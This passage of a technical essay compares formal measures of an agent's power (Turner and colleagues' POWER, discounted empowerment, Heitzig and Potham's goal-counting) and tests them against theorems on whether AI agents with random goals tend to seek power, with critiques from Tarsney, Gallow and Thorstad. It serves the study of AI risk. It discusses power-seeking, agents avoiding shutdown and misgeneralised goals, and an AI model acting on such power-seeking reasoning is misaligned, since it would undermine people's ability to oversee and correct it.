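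Both conclusions hold in the original fork. Turner and colleagues think forks leading to separate sets of long-run outcomes are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. If one set contains a copy of the other, their result about average reward applies, and the larger set also tends to give agents more POWER in the long run.

### What a new measure of power must satisfy

For a new measure to preserve the conclusion about power, three conditions are sufficient:

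- The measure depends only on the state's option set.
- It ignores the labels of states, so renaming them does not change the score.
- It never falls when the agent gains an option.

Suppose the option set of state s contains a copy of the option set of state s′. Then renaming some states turns every option in s′ into an option in s. The renaming does not change the score of s′, because the measure does not depend on labels. Adding any options the renamed set lacks gives the full option set of s and cannot lower the score, so s has at least as much power as s′.

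This derivation is not in the published paper, but Turner and colleagues prove a closely related lemma. It covers the average of any increasing function of the best attainable value, and its proof also combines a relabelling with the addition of options. The lemma therefore already allows some changes to the definition of power. For example, power could be the probability of finding an outcome worth at least 0.9. With independent uniform rewards, that probability is 10 per cent with one outcome to choose from and 19 per cent with two.

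The measures in this lemma depend on rewards, so the result holds only for "most" distributions. POWER stays the same under a relabelling if the reward distribution is relabelled along with the options. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabelling the distribution doesn't change it, so POWER meets all three conditions and the ranking holds without the qualifier "most". A causal measure that meets the conditions gives a ranking that doesn't depend on rewards, and "most" would then apply only to the agents' behaviour.

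The three conditions ensure only that the favoured state has *at least* as much power. A measure that gave every state the same score would satisfy all three. For the favoured state to have strictly more power, the measure must also rise when the agent gains one of the extra options.

Measures that fail are easy to find. Turner and colleagues describe a version of POWER, for agents that don't know everything they can do, that depends on more than the option set. In their example, one state has an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to a first outcome, another to a second, and all the rest to a third. A second state has equally many actions, half leading to one outcome and half to another. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly miss the two rare actions in the first state. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, ordinary POWER is 3/4 in the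 first state and 2/3 in the second. For an agent that has missed the rare actions, POWER in the first state falls to 1/2, so the second state ranks higher.

Measures of control over a particular thing can fail because they depend on how outcomes are labeled. Suppose that going left leads to a choice between a lit lamp and an unlit one, while going right leads to a choice among three outcomes in which the lamp is always unlit. The right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones. But an agent that goes left can decide whether the lamp is lit, which gives it 1 bit of control over the lamp, while an agent that goes right has no control over it. If the lamp stood for something people care about, such as whether they can switch a system off, control over it would be the measure of interest, and the symmetry would not show that agents tend to gain more of that control.

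Some measures of information fall when the agent gains an option. If an agent has two actions that reliably lead to different outcomes and chooses them equally often, its action carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. If it gains a third action that tosses a fair coin between the same two outcomes, and uses all three equally often, the information falls to 0.67 bits, because a third of the time its action gives no information about the outcome. Empowerment avoids this fall because it is maximised over the action probabilities, and the coin toss can be given a probability of zero.

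The coin toss also shows why the derivation requires a copy of the whole option set. The weaker copy condition in the theorem about POWER leaves out the coin toss because it is never uniquely best. A simple count of options meets all three conditions, but it gives 3 for a state with two reliable actions and a coin toss and 2 for a state with only two reliable actions, even though both states have the same POWER under independent uniform rewards. To work with the weaker copy condition, a measure must also be unaffected by options that are never uniquely best.

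The proof for states carries over to actions if each action leads to only one possible state, provided the agent cannot return to the choice after taking the action with fewer options. If an action can lead to several states, Turner and colleagues average the POWER of those states. This works because POWER is an average of values, and the value of an uncertain next state is the average of the values it might have. A measure of power that is not built from averages in this way needs a separate proof.

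Even when a measure meets the conditions, the symmetry supports its ranking of two states only if one state's option set contains a copy of the other's. A numerical measure such as empowerment can also rank the remaining pairs, so it seems to avoid Tarsney's problem that power cannot always rank an agent's options. But in those pairs, agents with most goals may well choose the state with the lower score.

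## Testing empowerment against the theorem

N-step empowerment is a poor match for the theorem. It concerns fixed sequences of actions and the state they produce at one chosen moment, whereas an option set describes policies that an agent follows forever, with later visits to states discounted.

### Problems with a fixed horizon

In an appendix to their paper, Turner and colleagues object that the horizon n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate. The result can depend on n. Suppose an agent starts at a crossroads and can go to X or Y, both of which lead straight back to the crossroads. Its empowerment is 1 bit when n is odd, because it can end up in either X or Y, and zero when n is even, because it always ends up at the crossroads. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same alternation, in which empowerment does not converge as n grows.

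Their other example compares two positions that have equal empowerment at every horizon. In a simple version, the agent passes through one of two intermediate states, M1 or M2, and then settles in one of two final states, F1 or F2. From the first position, M1 leads only to F1 and M2 only to F2. From the second, the agent can go from either intermediate state to either final state. Both positions have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon because the agent can reach either of two states at each step. But if M1 and F2 each give a reward of 1, the agent can collect both rewards only from the second position.

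Fixed sequences also cannot react to chance. Suppose an agent lands at random in one of two rooms. Each room has a button for a red door and a button for a blue door, with their positions swapped in the second room. An agent that must choose the left or right button in advance will go through each door half the time whichever it chooses, so its two-step empowerment is zero. An agent that follows a policy can look at the room first and choose its door every time.

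### From policies to a discounted future

Recent work often uses a version of empowerment that fits the theorem better. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, define it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's choice of policy to a single future state, sampled at a random time. The sample comes from one step ahead with probability 1 − γ, from two steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. At γ = 0.9 the average wait is ten steps. In symbols:

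Empowerment(s, γ) = the maximum, over all policy probabilities p(z), of Σ p(z) D(d_z ‖ q)

D(d ‖ q) = Σ d(s′) log₂ [d(s′) / q(s′)]

Here d_z(s′) is the probability that the sampled state is s′ if the agent follows policy z, and q is the average of the distributions d_z, weighted by p(z). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

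The distribution d_z is the policy's visit distribution with the present state left out and the rest multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ, the same two corrections that Turner and colleagues make in POWER. POWER is therefore the average, over reward functions, of the highest expected reward at the sampled state, and empowerment is the capacity of the same set of distributions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) likewise treats the two measures as different ways of reducing one partial ordering to a single number. The ordering is partial because two people can each have options that the other lacks, such as a wealthy person who cannot leave home and a poor person who can travel.

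*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) includes the present state among the sampled states. An agent that can step to any of K permanent outcomes then scores γ log₂ K bits instead of log₂ K, because a fraction 1 − γ of the samples are the present state, which carries no information about the agent's choice.

The discount rate now sets the timescale. At γ = 0, the measure equals one-step empowerment. Ji and colleagues calculated scores for a grid divided by a wall with one gap. At γ = 0.5, both the gap and the middle of each half scored highly, but at γ = 0.95, the high scores were concentrated around the gap.

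This version removes the oscillation. At the crossroads, a policy of always going to X and a policy of always going to Y give different samples except when the sample falls on the crossroads. Empowerment is 1/(1 + γ) bits, which is 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. In any finite environment, this version of empowerment converges as γ approaches 1 because each policy's discounted distribution converges.

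The new version also separates states A and C in Turner and colleagues' eight-state example, which n-step empowerment does not:

| State | POWER, very patient agent | n-step empowerment, any n | Policy-based empowerment, very patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A | 0.58 | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| C | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

From A, the agent can choose to be in either A or B at any one moment. But an agent that goes to B whenever possible still spends half its time in A, so half its samples look the same as those of an agent that never leaves A.

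The two positions with intermediate and final states remain tied. The sampled state is intermediate with probability 1 − γ and final with probability γ. In either case, it can reveal at most one choice between two alternatives, even if the agent made two independent choices, so both positions score 1 bit at every discount rate.

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted for such cases, perhaps by taking the capacity from the agent's actions to whole trajectories of states. The first position would then score 1 bit and the second 2 bits. They still think POWER suits Markov decision processes better, because its definition uses optimal value. The adjustment also has a drawback. When every move is certain to succeed, the adjusted measure depends only on the number of possible trajectories, so C would score log₂ 3 bits even though one of its three options is never uniquely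 best.

### A ranking that needs no rewards

Policy-based empowerment meets the three conditions under which the theorem's conclusion about power also applies to it. It depends only on the option set, because its formula contains only the policies' distributions. Relabelling the states doesn't change its value, because this only reorders the terms in the sum. Adding an option cannot lower its value, because the agent can leave the new option unused.

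The measure also works with the weaker copy condition, which ignores options that are never uniquely best. At a given discount rate, such an option either duplicates another or is a mixture of others. Instead of choosing the mixture, the agent can choose at random among the options in it, in the same proportions. This leaves the probabilities of future states unchanged, and those states carry at least as much information about which policy the agent chose.

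*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) proves the general facts behind this step. One channel can imitate another by randomising its input exactly when each of the other's output distributions is a mixture of its own. Two channels can imitate each other exactly when they have the same extreme points, which are the output distributions that are not mixtures of others. Nasser also considers games in which a player chooses a channel's input and receives a payoff that depends on its output. One channel can imitate another if and only if it allows at least as high an average payoff in every such game. An option set that can imitate another therefore does at least as well under every reward function and has at least as much capacity.

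It follows that if the option set of s contains a copy of the options of s′ that matter, then

Empowerment(s, γ) ≥ Empowerment(s′, γ) at every discount rate.

Unlike the result for POWER, this result holds without the qualifier "most". The same argument applies to the long-run patterns available to a very patient agent. Where the theorem about behaviour also applies, agents are at least as likely to choose the larger side of a fork as the smaller side, and the larger side gives them at least as much empowerment. Weak convergence therefore still holds when power is defined as empowerment, at least when each action leads to a single state.

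Actions with uncertain results need more care, because averaging empowerment over the possible next states, as Turner and colleagues do with POWER, can reverse the inequality. Suppose going left and going right each lead to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each side has two permanent outcomes:

- On the left, one room lets the agent pick its outcome with certainty, while the other decides by a coin toss.
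- On the right, both rooms let the agent aim for an outcome and get it 75 per cent of the time.

A policy that aims for one outcome throughout succeeds 75 per cent of the time on either side, so the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones. With independent uniform rewards, average POWER is 7/12 on both sides. Average empowerment is 0.5 bits on the left but only 0.19 on the right, because a 75 per cent success rate conveys much less than half a bit, even though it is halfway between a coin toss and certainty.

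The inequality holds again if one calculates a single capacity for all the options that remain after the action, instead of averaging over the rooms. The copy condition for actions applies to exactly that set of options. But the score then describes the agent's control before it learns which room it has reached, which is arguably a less natural measure of how much power the action brings.

### The size of the set of reachable distributions

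Capacity has a geometric meaning that helps explain when an extra option increases it. With three possible outcomes, every distribution over them is a point in a triangle, and at each corner one outcome is certain. Each of an agent's options is one of these points, and mixtures of the options fill the space between them.

Take two options that give the outcomes probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The agent conveys most by using them equally often, which makes the average distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence of the first option from this average is

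0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0.447 bits.

The second option is equally far away, so the capacity is 0.447 bits. If the central point were anywhere else, at least one of the options would be further from it. In general, empowerment is the smallest radius that covers all the options from a single centre:

Empowerment(s, γ) = the minimum, over all distributions q, of the largest D(d_z ‖ q)

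The radius can also be interpreted in terms of time. Suppose an agent repeatedly restarts from the same state until it reaches a particular outcome. Under the average distribution above, reaching the first outcome takes 1/0.45, or about 2.2, attempts on average. If the agent commits to the first option, the average falls to 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of this waiting time when the agent commits to an option, where one bit corresponds to halving the wait.

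Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine developed this picture in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021; published at ICLR 2022). They studied algorithms that learn distinguishable policies, called skills, before anyone specifies a reward. They showed that maximising the information between skills and states selects only policies at the corners of the reachable set, each of which is optimal for some reward function. The selected policies all diverge equally from the average, and no reachable distribution diverges from it more.

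Several papers from 2026 build on this result. Ji and colleagues use it to prove that empowerment is the radius of the reachable set in both finite and continuous environments. The centre need not be a physical one. In one of their grids, the agent starts in a hallway, and a key opens areas that are otherwise closed. A policy trained to seek empowerment fetches the key before going to the middle of the grid.

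Bastankhah and colleagues use the geometry to study changes in an agent's controls. In their example, two versions of a game differ only in which button makes the character jump and which makes it crouch. A policy that jumped in one version and crouched in the other would blend the outcomes of two simpler policies, so it would lie between corners. An agent maximising empowerment would therefore not select it.

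Ji and colleagues also connect the radius to rewards. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states, the average reward that an agent can get by choosing its best skill is at least about 0.34 for each bit that its skills convey. This bound is loose, since an agent with a free choice between two states (one bit) averages 0.80. The bound also does not rank states, and ranking them by bits can give a different order from ranking them by average reward when neither option set contains a copy of the other.

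At a larger scale, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to seek states from which they could carry out many distinguishable skills. In the survival game Crafter, the researchers measured empowerment over the agent's inventory. The agents learned to collect resources, make tools, build shelters and fight off enemies. They unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier methods that explore without external rewards. As in the earlier experiments with empowerment as an objective, the results show only which states score highly on the measure.

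### Useful options that add no empowerment

The stronger half of Turner and colleagues' theorem does not hold for empowerment. When the larger option set has a useful option left over, POWER is strictly higher if rewards are independent draws from the same continuous, bounded distribution and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, but empowerment may be no higher.

Suppose the agent with options (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gains a third, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The new option is the only best choice for an agent that wants the third outcome, because it raises the chance of that outcome from 10 to 20 per cent. But the new option's divergence from the central point (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) is only 0.064 bits, far inside the radius of 0.447. An agent that conveys as much information as possible would never use this option, so empowerment stays at 0.447 bits.

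With independent uniform rewards on permanent outcomes, the effect on value is small but real:

| | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.447 bits | 0.447 bits |
| POWER | 0.6167 | 0.6188 |
| Probability that the third option is best | – | 1/12 |

A slightly better third option would not raise empowerment. If the first two outcomes remain equally likely under that option, empowerment begins to rise only when the probability of the third outcome reaches about 40 per cent. Below that level, the agent can get much better at obtaining something it might want without any change in its empowerment.

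The failure also occurs when actions are reliable. In the example with intermediate and final states, every move succeeds, and the second position offers two useful routes that the first lacks. At γ = 1/2 with independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.617 in the first position and 0.667 in the second, while both have 1 bit of empowerment. An agent choosing between separate copies of the two positions would choose the second more than half the time but gain no empowerment by doing so.

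Such options are not rare. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the number of distinct skills that maximise information is at most the number of states, unless an unusual number of corners are equally far from the centre. The reachable set can have far more corners. With eight states and three actions, the upper limit is 3⁸, or 6,561 corners, compared with eight skills. Each corner is the best option for some reward function, but removing a corner that no skill uses would leave empowerment unchanged. In one of their examples with three states, only two skills are needed even though the reachable set has other corners.

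Empowerment does rise if the new option is further from the old centre than the old radius. This always happens when the option can lead to a state that none of the others visit, because the old centre gives that state zero probability and the divergence is infinite. A choice among three permanent outcomes therefore gives strictly more empowerment than a choice between two of them, as in the simple forks that motivate the theorem. For strict convergence in general, the copy condition would have to require that the leftover option be easy to tell apart from what the agent could already do, as well as useful for some goal.

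## Checking the reward distribution

When neither option set contains a copy of the other, empowerment still ranks the two positions, but which one most agents choose depends on which goals are common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, by empowerment or any other measure, can match agents' choices under every distribution of goals that treats outcomes alike.

### Four ways to compare sets of lotteries

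In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent picks a branch at each choice node, while each branch of a chance node has a fixed probability. There are at least three final outcomes. Every path ends in one of them, and only these outcomes have utilities. The agent maximises expected utility, breaks ties at random and may also choose at random elsewhere.

Because the agent can randomise, the set of lotteries available from a position contains every mixture of its members. With three outcomes, the set is a point, a line segment or a filled polygon without dents, inside the triangle of all possible lotteries. Tarsney treats power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so a position gives more power if its set is larger. There are four versions of "larger":

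| Relation | Position X gives more power than Y if | Chance that a random agent chooses X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | More than half |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, away from its boundary | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | At least half |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | More than half |

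The last column holds for every distribution of utilities that meets Tarsney's conditions for random goals.

If X offers every lottery that Y does and at least one more, no agent strictly prefers Y. Since Y's set of lotteries is convex, a straight line separates it from the extra lottery. The direction perpendicular to that line gives a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in Y. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so agents that strictly prefer X have positive probability.

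If Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set, we can take an agent's favourite lottery in Y, move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and still have a lottery in X's set. So every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes can do better in X than in Y.

Permuted inclusion is close to the copy condition, but Tarsney allows any relabelling, not just swaps of pairs. The proof resembles the earlier pairing argument. Symmetry makes Y and its relabelled copy equally likely to be preferred, and the extra lotteries in X cannot make X less likely to be preferred than the copy.

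Tarsney gives a counterexample to any stronger claim. Going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does, so an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up.

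In this case, empowerment is zero after going up and about 0.03 bits after going down. With independent uniform utilities, POWER is 0.5 after going up and 0.528 after going down. Agents are still no more likely to go down, so a strict gain in empowerment does not guarantee strict convergence, even when one set contains a copy of the other.

Permuted interiority guarantees that more agents prefer X to Y than prefer Y to X. Every agent that prefers the relabelled copy of Y to Y also prefers X to Y, and by symmetry these agents are as common as those that prefer Y to the copy. But some agents prefer Y to the copy only by a tiny margin, and because X extends a little beyond the copy in every direction, they prefer X to Y.

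The agent is still not certain to choose X. Suppose Y gives the third outcome a probability of 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. X starts with 80 per cent on the first outcome and lets the agent shift up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that cares only about the third outcome will choose Y.

### Why no complete ranking works

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, so Tarsney considers whether a numerical measure could rank them. One natural candidate is the average, over all events (sets of outcomes), of the highest probability that the agent could give each event. This would rank every pair, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking is convergent for all the permitted distributions.

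The proof compares two positions. With three outcomes, they are:

- Option A, where the agent rules out one outcome and the other two become equally likely.
- Option B, where the agent raises one outcome's probability to 3/5 and the other two have 1/5 each.

Every lottery available from A gives each outcome a probability of at most 1/2, and every lottery available from B gives each outcome at least 1/5. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, and relabelling the outcomes doesn't change this because each set is symmetric in the three outcomes.

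Suppose every agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. It can expect at most 1/2 from A and 3/5 from B, so it chooses B. Now suppose every agent values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It can expect 1 from A, by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 4/5 from B, so it chooses A. Both populations are symmetric if each outcome is equally likely to be the one valued differently from the other two.

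These populations exclude most patterns of utilities, so they do not quite meet Tarsney's conditions, but populations very close to them do. If 99 per cent of agents have one good outcome and the other 1 per cent have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, every pattern is possible and more than 99 per cent of agents choose B. If 99 per cent have one bad outcome instead, more than 99 per cent choose A. A complete ranking must place A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A, and either way it fails even weak convergence for one of these populations.

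Counting rearrangements gives the same result. The utilities 1, 0 and 0 have three distinct arrangements, all of which favour B, while all three arrangements of 1, 1 and 0 favour A. So no claim about A and B can hold for most members of every orbit.

Tarsney explains the conflict by distinguishing agents that are easy to please from agents that are hard to please. An easily pleased agent finds nearly every outcome fine and benefits most from protection against the few terrible ones, while a hard-to-please agent finds nearly every outcome worthless and benefits most from the power to make a rare good one more likely. Other patterns of utilities favour other powers. For example, an agent that sees most outcomes as about equally good mainly needs influence over the exceptions. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power based on first principles alone must either leave some pairs unranked or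 fail to predict what agents choose.

### How POWER and empowerment rank the two options

Empowerment ranks A first. Both options are symmetric, so the agent conveys most information by using its three choices equally often, which gives each outcome an average probability of 1/3. The two capacities are:

A: log₂[(1/2)/(1/3)] = 0.585 bits

B: (3/5) log₂[(3/5)/(1/3)] + (2/5) log₂[(1/5)/(1/3)] = 0.214 bits

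Under A, the agent cannot have ruled out the outcome that occurs, so observing that outcome eliminates one of the agent's three possible choices. Under B, every outcome is compatible with all three choices.

These figures are the same whatever the agents want. POWER, which here is the average utility that an agent can expect when it chooses well, changes with their goals:

| Agents' goals | POWER of A | POWER of B | Share choosing A |
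|---|---|---|---|
| One good outcome, two bad | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Two good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Independent uniform utilities | 0.625 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 60% of agents have one good outcome, 40% have two | 0.70 | 0.68 | 40% |

Suppose an agent's utilities are a, b and c, from best to worst. A is worth (a + b)/2 to the agent and B is worth (3a + b + c)/5, so A is better when b is more than a third of the way from c to a. If the utilities are independent and uniform, b is equally likely to fall anywhere between c and a, so A is better with probability 2/3, which gives the figure of 67 per cent.

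The last row shows that the option with higher POWER may not be the one most agents choose, even when POWER is calculated with the right distribution of goals. An agent with two good outcomes gains 0.2 by choosing A, while an agent with one gains 0.1 by choosing B. Most agents choose B once more than half have a single good outcome, but A's POWER stays higher until that share reaches two-thirds, because the gains from choosing A are larger.

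Tarsney's average over events has the same problem. It equals POWER when a separate fair coin toss sets the agent's utility for each outcome to 1 or 0. The average is higher for A (0.6875) than for B (0.65), but such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Of the eight possible patterns of utilities, the agent prefers A in three, prefers B in three and is indifferent in two.

Empowerment does not always favour the option that protects against bad outcomes. Tarsney's construction works for any number of outcomes above two. With n outcomes, A still lets the agent rule one out and leaves the rest equally likely, while B gives the chosen outcome a probability of 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2). With 20 outcomes, empowerment is 0.074 bits for A and 0.079 for B, so the ranking reverses, but agents with one bad outcome still choose A and those with one good outcome still choose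 B.

We can therefore calculate an agent's empowerment without knowing its goals, but we need to know something about those goals to predict whether it will seek empowerment. Leaving goals out is an advantage when we measure how much a system could affect the world, because people who disagree about what the system wants can still agree on the score. But the score then lacks information relevant to predicting the system's choices, which POWER at least includes.

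### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is a compromise between the two approaches, because it refers to a person's possible goals but not to their actual ones. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they describe an earlier version as essentially counting the goals that a person can achieve.

In this framework, a goal is a set of states that the person might want to reach. The person's capability C for a goal is the probability that they reach it when they try, discounted for delay. Their power is:

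I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum covers all possible goals. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. For example, discounting all of a person's capabilities by the same factor must not change the ranking of situations, which leads to a power of C. The combined score of two independent situations must equal the sum of their separate scores, which leads to the logarithm. Under a further axiom, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. This requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2.

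An exponent of 1 breaks this last axiom, but it gives the simple form that is never below empowerment for a fully rational person who makes one choice and has single outcomes as goals. The radius formula leads to a short proof:

- Let m(s) be the highest probability that the person can give to outcome s, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes.
- Choose q(s) = m(s)/Z as the centre. No option gives s a probability greater than m(s), which equals Z times q(s).
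- Every option's divergence from this centre is therefore at most log₂ Z.
- Empowerment is the smallest radius that covers all the options, so it cannot be more than log₂ Z, which is I at exponent 1.

For option A, Z is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so I is 0.585 bits, the same as A's empowerment. For option B, Z is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8, so I is 0.848 bits, far above B's empowerment of 0.214. The goal-counting measure therefore ranks B first. It also ranks B first at the recommended exponent of 2, where A scores −0.415 and B scores 0.111. Scores can be negative here because the person may be unable to reach any of the listed goals reliably.

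B comes first because of the choice of goals. If each goal is a single outcome, the calculation covers only agents for whom one outcome is good and the others are worthless, and these agents choose B. If each goal is instead to reach either of two acceptable outcomes, A achieves any such goal with certainty and B achieves it 80 per cent of the time, so at exponent 1 A scores 1.585 bits and B scores 1.263. A also comes first if the goals include both the single outcomes and the pairs, whether the exponent is 1 or 2.

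The list of goals thus affects the measure in much the same way as a probability distribution over goals would. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the measure, for example because some goals have many more variants than others. One remedy they suggest is to make every individual state a goal, but in Tarsney's example this is the choice that ranks B first. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely a person is to have them, which would make the prior explicit. However, they did not design the measure to predict what an AI system will do.

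### Leaving less to chance

Gallow assumes that an agent's desire for each possible world is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, and derives what the agent is likely to choose. The expected utility of an act is the average of these desires, weighted by the probability of each world. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility varies as much as a single desire does. If an act could lead to many worlds, high and low desires tend to cancel out, so its expected utility varies less. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for a sure outcome, 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.1 for an even lottery over 100 worlds.

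In a choice between two acts, both are equally likely to be best, because their expected utilities are symmetric around the same average. With three or more acts, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be either best or worst. Suppose an agent can choose a sure outcome or either of two coin tosses, with five different outcomes in all. The sure outcome has a 36.6 per cent chance of being best, and each coin toss has a 31.7 per cent chance.

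Gallow's theorem assumes that no two acts can lead to the same world, so it does not apply to A and B, which share their outcomes. Direct calculation shows that 68 per cent of agents choose A when utilities are independent and normally distributed, close to the 67 per cent when they are uniformly distributed.

Gallow does not think this bias supports the usual predictions about AI. An agent that improves its own cognition may find it harder to foresee its later choices, and keeping a disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down. The bias is also small, and a choice can be more likely than the alternatives but still unlikely. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

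However, a position's power depends on how many plans it leaves open as well as on how certain their results are. If the two coin tosses lie behind one door and the sure outcome behind another, 63 per cent of agents choose the door with the coin tosses. Even if lotteries with many more possible results replace the coin tosses, no more than half of agents choose the sure outcome. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, although such acts need not involve staying alive or gaining resources.

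Sometimes the position with more options offers less certainty about their outcomes. Suppose one position offers a choice between two sure outcomes, and another offers a choice among three lotteries, each spread evenly over 100 outcomes. No outcome appears in more than one lottery, so we can always tell from the result which lottery the agent chose. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit in the first position and 1.585 bits in the second. But if agents' desires for the outcomes are independent and normally distributed, about 71 per cent of agents prefer the first position, because their desires for the 100 outcomes in each lottery mostly cancel out.

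Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliability affects the scores here. With single outcomes as goals and an exponent of 2, the sure outcomes score 1 bit and the lotteries score −5.06 bits. Agents' choices would again change if they had different goals. If they cared only about which group of 100 an outcome belonged to, and valued each group and each sure outcome independently, three in five would choose the lotteries.

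### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's impossibility result matters less for agents that could gain almost complete control. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery in the triangle, so no other position offers it a higher expected value, whatever its goals. Absolute power also has the highest possible empowerment, which is 1.585 bits with three outcomes.

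No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the set of lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent can give any one of the three outcomes a 95 per cent chance, leaving each of the others a 2.5 per cent chance. This position has 1.25 bits of empowerment. By interiority, every agent that is not indifferent prefers it to B. None of the four relations ranks it above A, because an agent in A can rule out an outcome completely, but with independent uniform utilities only one agent in 19 prefers A.

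That share also depends on the agents' goals. If every agent has two equally good outcomes, they all prefer A, because near-absolute power leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of the bad outcome. Under every distribution, an agent loses very little by choosing near-absolute power, but even a small loss can determine the choice if enough agents face it.

Goals matter even more when gaining power is risky. Suppose an agent can keep A or gamble on absolute power, and it gets its worst outcome if the gamble fails. An agent with one good outcome expects 0.5 from A and 1 from absolute power, so it will accept up to a 50 per cent risk of failure. An agent with two good outcomes already gets everything it wants from A, so it will accept no risk. With independent uniform utilities, the highest risk an agent will accept averages 25 per cent.

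Tarsney recognises this limit. Near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their other prospects are very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. If future AI agents instead live among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off desirable alternatives, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

### From counting reward functions to predicting behaviour

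Even if a clear majority of possible goals favor an action, we may not be able to infer that a particular agent is likely to take it. Thorstad agrees with Gallow that agents may not pursue everything that would help them, and adds that scruples can be the reason. Most people would not rob a bank for money, because they also care about other people and the law.

This is a good objection to informal arguments that consider one goal at a time. It is weaker against Tarsney's theorems, where a utility function ranks complete outcomes and can therefore include all the agent's scruples about the results of its actions. Tarsney discusses scruples about the actions themselves separately. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse to seek it whatever the benefits, so no goal would be certain to attract every agent. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion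 to power seems no more likely than an attraction to it, so the weaker forms of convergence could still hold.

Thorstad's more fundamental objection is to counting rearrangements of an agent's rewards. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers two readings of the claim that most rearrangements favour an option. If the claim is about how a particular agent decides, the rearrangements are irrelevant, because the agent acts on the rewards it has. If it is about which agents might have existed, it assumes that a slightly different design or environment could easily have produced the rearranged rewards. Thorstad argues that this assumption underestimates designers and needs its own argument.

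The 2026 paper illustrates the point with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but the person could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of value assignments that rank a crime highest from half to three-quarters, but it does not make the person more likely to become a criminal.

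Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial reply in a passage that Thorstad quotes. They conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They also conjecture that training under most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond what they proved.

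A more modest reply uses the count only for cases where training fails. In the earlier fork, with one lasting outcome on the left and two on the right, a very patient agent with random goals goes right two-thirds of the time. If training gives 90 per cent of agents goals that lead them left, as the designers want, and the rest end up with random goals, then one agent in 15 goes right. The two-thirds figure comes from the theorem, but the failure rate has to come from evidence about training. Tarsney's case for concern similarly relies on the premise that nobody can be very confident before deployment that training has removed an unwanted tendency. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

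This reply still assumes that failures produce random goals, and the evidence on that is mixed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also developed the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A symmetric distribution doesn't capture two features of this mistaken goal. It was closely related to the intended goal, unlike a random rearrangement of rewards. But it was also a means to that goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will pursue such means.

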